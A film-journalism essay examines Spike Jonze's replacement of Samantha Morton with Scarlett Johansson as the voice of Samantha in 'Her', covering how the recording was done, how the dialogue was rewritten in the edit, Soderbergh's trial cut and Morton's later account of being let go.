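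Jonze said even less at the New York press conference in October. Asked how the replacement had changed the tone of the character and the film, he hesitated, praised both actresses equally and said, "I would rather leave it at that," according to Balfour's transcript. A month later, at AFI Fest in Hollywood, he went back to his June explanation almost word for word, as In Contention reported. He repeated it to NPR in December and to Monks Kaufman in February 2014, when he added that he had let Morton go "unfortunately and very painfully."

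Jonze seems to have settled on this explanation early and stuck to it. He always says that what he and Morton did together wasn't what the character needed, which is considerate because he shares the blame and avoids calling her acting bad. The bluntest phrase is "wasn't right," which the Los Angeles Times quotes about her vocal performance. Jonze doesn't say what was missing, and he had good reason not to, since anything he said Johansson had added would have sounded like a complaint about an old friend.

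### What the character needed

Mark Harris's profile of Jonze, "Him and Her," in the October 14, 2013, issue of New York magazine, reportedly goes further. Rebecca Hiscott, who recommended the profile on Longreads, wrote that it follows Jonze through the making of the film and his attempts to correct "a cinematic gamble that hasn't paid off." Jacob Kastrenakes gives a reason for the change in *How Spike Jonze stepped away from genius screenwriters for ‘Her’*, a short summary of the profile for The Verge. He writes that the original voice was coming across as a little too caring, and that Jonze realized she needed to be a bit more emotional.

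Those are Kastrenakes's words about Harris's article, not a quotation from Jonze. They are compatible, because a nurse can care for a patient all day and keep her own feelings out of it. If Samantha mainly looked after Theodore, she would be close to the product he paid for, and it would be hard to believe that she wants things for herself and eventually leaves.

Some of what Jonze and his editors said elsewhere fits this reading. Eric Zumbrunnen, one of the two editors, told The Hollywood Reporter that they rewrote some of the scene where Theodore talks to Samantha after his blind date, to make it clear that she "was connecting with him" and "feeling for him," and that the conversation was drawing them closer. A Samantha who merely comforted Theodore wouldn't have done that. Jonze spoke much more freely about his instructions to Johansson than about Morton's shortcomings. Those instructions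 also concern what Samantha feels for the first time, and hardly mention how she treats Theodore.

### Recording Johansson

Johansson described the work to the director Darren Aronofsky in Interview's *Scarlett Johansson*, published before the film opened. She knew Jonze slightly through another director, Bennett Miller, and read the script because Jonze wanted to try out the character with her. They had planned on lunch and a read-through but worked for nine hours. She remembered eating hummus in his kitchen, exhausted, and asking whether the whole process would be like this.

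Jonze recalled at AFI Fest that he was in New York for their first session, and Johansson came over to read a bunch of scenes. He told her that a newly created Samantha has no fears, doubts, insecurities or baggage, because people learn those things. He thought that was when Johansson realized the job would be harder than she had expected. In a similar account from NPR, she arrived thinking a voice-over would be fun. Jonze told her the film was a "two-hander," a story carried by two actors, and that the audience had to fall in love with both characters.

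This was hard because actors usually work out how a character would react from what has happened to her before, and nothing has happened to Samantha before. "She has no opinion on anything until she forms it right then," Johansson told Aronofsky. When Samantha says she likes something, she has to sound as if she is finding that out as she speaks. Jonze said in New York that Samantha goes through painful experiences during the film and learns self-doubt from them, so Johansson had to play her without self-doubt at first and then introduce it at the right speed.

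Johansson said that Jonze wanted levity, curiosity and depth, and that the tone of her voice was "ultimately sort of unimportant." Many admirers of the performance would disagree, since they mention her low, slightly husky voice first. She may have meant that her tone was the one thing she didn't need to work on.

According to Time, Jonze hoped to find an unknown actress, or one who would do the part uncredited, so that the audience wouldn't picture anybody in particular. But he liked Johansson, who was already one of the most recognizable film stars in the world, and evidently decided that her performance was worth the risk. Olivia Wilde, who was in the cast and so not a neutral judge, argued in New York magazine that Johansson's fame didn't matter, because even people who know the voice and start by imagining her end up with a Samantha of their own.

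Johansson expected to record for about four days, but she and Jonze worked for about four months in a Hollywood studio. In some sessions Phoenix acted with her in the same room, which he had never done with Morton. In others Jonze acted opposite her, or she spoke to a playback of scenes Phoenix had already shot.

Johansson found each way of recording useful for something different. When she recorded with Phoenix, the scene changed every time because he was performing live. When she recorded with Jonze, she drew on the familiarity that had grown between them. Recording to playback made her feel a bit like a composer writing music to a picture. She couldn't say which of these recordings ended up in the film. Phoenix was preparing for another film with Paul Thomas Anderson at the time, and she told the Los Angeles Times that he had been "really generous with his time."

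On set, Phoenix and Morton could adjust to each other. In the playback sessions, only Johansson could adjust, because Phoenix had already recorded his performance in response to Morton. When she and Jonze started, she didn't know whether anything she did would work, because he had to fit it into what he had shot.

### A character the editors could rewrite

Samantha never appears on screen, so Jonze and his editors could remove every word Morton had spoken and leave the footage unchanged. Most directors who lose faith in a leading performance after the shoot can't do much about it, because replacing an actor who appears on screen means bringing back everyone who shared a scene with her, rebuilding the sets and filming again.

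They could also change what Samantha said, since nobody sees her lips and new lines didn't have to match them. Zumbrunnen said this gave him and his co-editor, Jeff Buchanan, plenty of chances to rewrite. He compared it to re-shooting a character as often as he wanted, according to ArtsJournal's *Spike Jonze Makes Amazing Movies*.

Changing Samantha's lines was difficult because they had to fit the existing footage of Phoenix as Theodore. If he laughed in a close-up, Samantha had to have just said something funny. If he paused for two seconds, her new line had to fit in two seconds, or the editors had to find another shot. They had more freedom when he was facing away from the camera, because they could give him new lines too.

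In an interview with Monks Kaufman, Jonze compared the process to painting, though he admitted that he doesn't know how to paint. You add a pale green and decide it needs to be darker. But then it's too close to the color beside it, so you have to darken the land to set it apart from the ocean. Similarly, each new reading by Johansson could change the meaning of a look on Phoenix's face, and then the next exchange might need work too. Jonze said that he and the editors spent 12 hours a day together and rewrote dialogue "all the time," and that this is why his films take a year to edit.

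They did much of it in a large house in the Hollywood Hills that belonged to the film's producer, Megan Ellison, until the neighbors objected to having an office there.

In August 2013, about two months before the October 12 premiere, Jonze also shot additional scenes, some newly imagined and others he had originally wanted to film but hadn't. He replaced Morton's voice, but as SBS makes clear, Phoenix gave much of the performance seen in the film while Morton was talking to him. Time therefore overstates the change when it says that Jonze scrapped what he had done with Morton and "rewrote and reshot the part."

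Monks Kaufman asked whether the immediacy between the two characters was an illusion created by editing. Jonze said it wasn't, because Phoenix had really connected with Morton on the set, and Johansson had really connected with Phoenix in the studio months later. He said the film wouldn't work otherwise. But he conceded that all filmmaking is manipulation, starting with where to put the camera, and said he aimed for "honest manipulation."

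This is a fair defense, although the answer to her question is partly yes. In many scenes the audience watches Phoenix listen to Morton but hears Johansson. Both halves of the conversation are sincere, but they happened at different times, and the editors had to make them seem simultaneous.

Jonze's claim that such a change was "pretty normal" for him may refer to "Where the Wild Things Are." Michelle Williams was reportedly his first choice to voice KW, one of several monsters, but Lauren Ambrose has the part in the finished film. That would be a limited precedent, because Samantha is one of the two leads in a love story and Morton had spent two months performing the role with her co-star.

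### Soderbergh's 24 hours

Jonze's second problem in the editing room was that the film was two and a half hours long. He had written the script by putting in everything he was thinking about, and now he had trouble deciding what to take out. He asked for help from Steven Soderbergh, the director of "Traffic" and "Ocean's Eleven." Jonze called him "the smartest, fastest editor-filmmaker I know" in Harris's profile, as quoted in The Playlist's *Steven Soderbergh Did His Own Influential Edit Of Spike Jonze’s ‘Her’*.

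Soderbergh received the film on a Thursday, with instructions to be radical and shock them. Within 24 hours he had cut it to 90 minutes. He told Jonze that the cut was only a set of things to think about, not a proposal for the finished film.

Jonze didn't use Soderbergh's version. The released film runs 126 minutes, roughly 24 minutes shorter than the cut he gave Soderbergh and 36 minutes longer than the one he got back. But he made many of the cuts Soderbergh suggested, which he called "a really good kind of pain," and borrowed some of the connections Soderbergh had made between scenes that weren't originally next to each other. He said the exercise gave him the confidence to cut some big things he hadn't been ready to lose. It probably helped that Soderbergh hadn't spent a year with the material and wasn't attached to any of the scenes.

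The biggest cut seems to have been a documentary within the film, featuring Chris Cooper, who had won an Oscar for Jonze's "Adaptation." Cooper doesn't appear in the finished film, although he and Soderbergh are thanked in the end credits, according to HuffPost (2013). Jonze also removed some of another character's backstory. When Time asked about earlier versions, Jonze wouldn't discuss them.

He was more willing to defend having shot the scenes. He told Harris that he needs to film certain things "even if nobody else thinks they're going to be in the movie." He said he sometimes needs "room to fall," and at other times depends on his friends to save him. That is an expensive way to work on a $23 million film, but it resembles how he wrote the script, trying several ambitious versions of a scene before he found the simple one.

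### Morton's account

Morton talked about losing the role on the podcast Happy Sad Confused in August 2026, while promoting Christopher Nolan's "The Odyssey." She was still sad about it, according to *Samantha Morton reveals how she feels about being replaced by Scarlett Johansson*. "It does hurt when you're fired from something," she said, using a blunter word than Jonze had. Cierro reports that she didn't hold it against Johansson, whose voice she called beautiful and very expressive.

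Morton said she would have liked another chance in the booth to do an American accent. She described her English Samantha as "very, very different" from the one in the film.

A new accent probably wouldn't have kept Morton in the role. Jonze had listened to her English Samantha every day for two months and could have asked for an American one at any point. If Kastrenakes's summary is accurate, the problem was the character's feelings, which an accent wouldn't necessarily change. But Jonze was prepared to spend months recording Johansson in different ways and rewriting her lines as he went. Morton had performed under the constraints of a film set, before anyone had seen how her performance worked with the pictures. One more session with her seems a modest thing to want, and Jonze hasn't publicly explained why he didn't try it.

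Her account also complicates a popular version of events. IMDb's trivia section states that Jonze decided to recast the role "with Morton's blessing," which suggests that he asked her first and she agreed. This claim probably comes from The List's *Director Spike Jonze on the Oscar-nominated Her*, in which Jonze recalled that Morton had been very gracious and had told him to do what the film needed, adding, "I love you and I support you." The article appeared in early 2014, but he probably said this in November 2013, because he had just come from the YouTube Music Awards, held early that month.

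If Morton said that, she was kind about it, but The List places the conversation after Jonze had brought in Johansson. By then Morton could accept the decision or object to it, but it was too late for her to give permission. We also have her reply only from Jonze, who had an interest in the parting being friendly. His account may still be true, and Morton may have meant what she said and still been hurt 13 years later.

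Jonze credited Morton as an associate producer and said that her "DNA" is still in the film, though he told NPR that her voice "isn't anywhere" in it. The remark about her DNA may not console her much, but it accurately describes how he made the film. Phoenix's pauses, smiles and hurt looks were often responses to Morton, and Johansson had to build her own performance around them.

Johansson won the best actress award at the Rome Film Festival, but the Golden Globes ruled her voice-only performance ineligible. In The Village Voice, Stephanie Zacharek, who found much of the film labored, wrote that it "might have been unbearable without her." Zacharek wasn't comparing her with Morton, though. Jonze doesn't appear to have released any of Morton's recordings, so people outside the production can't judge whether he was right to replace her.
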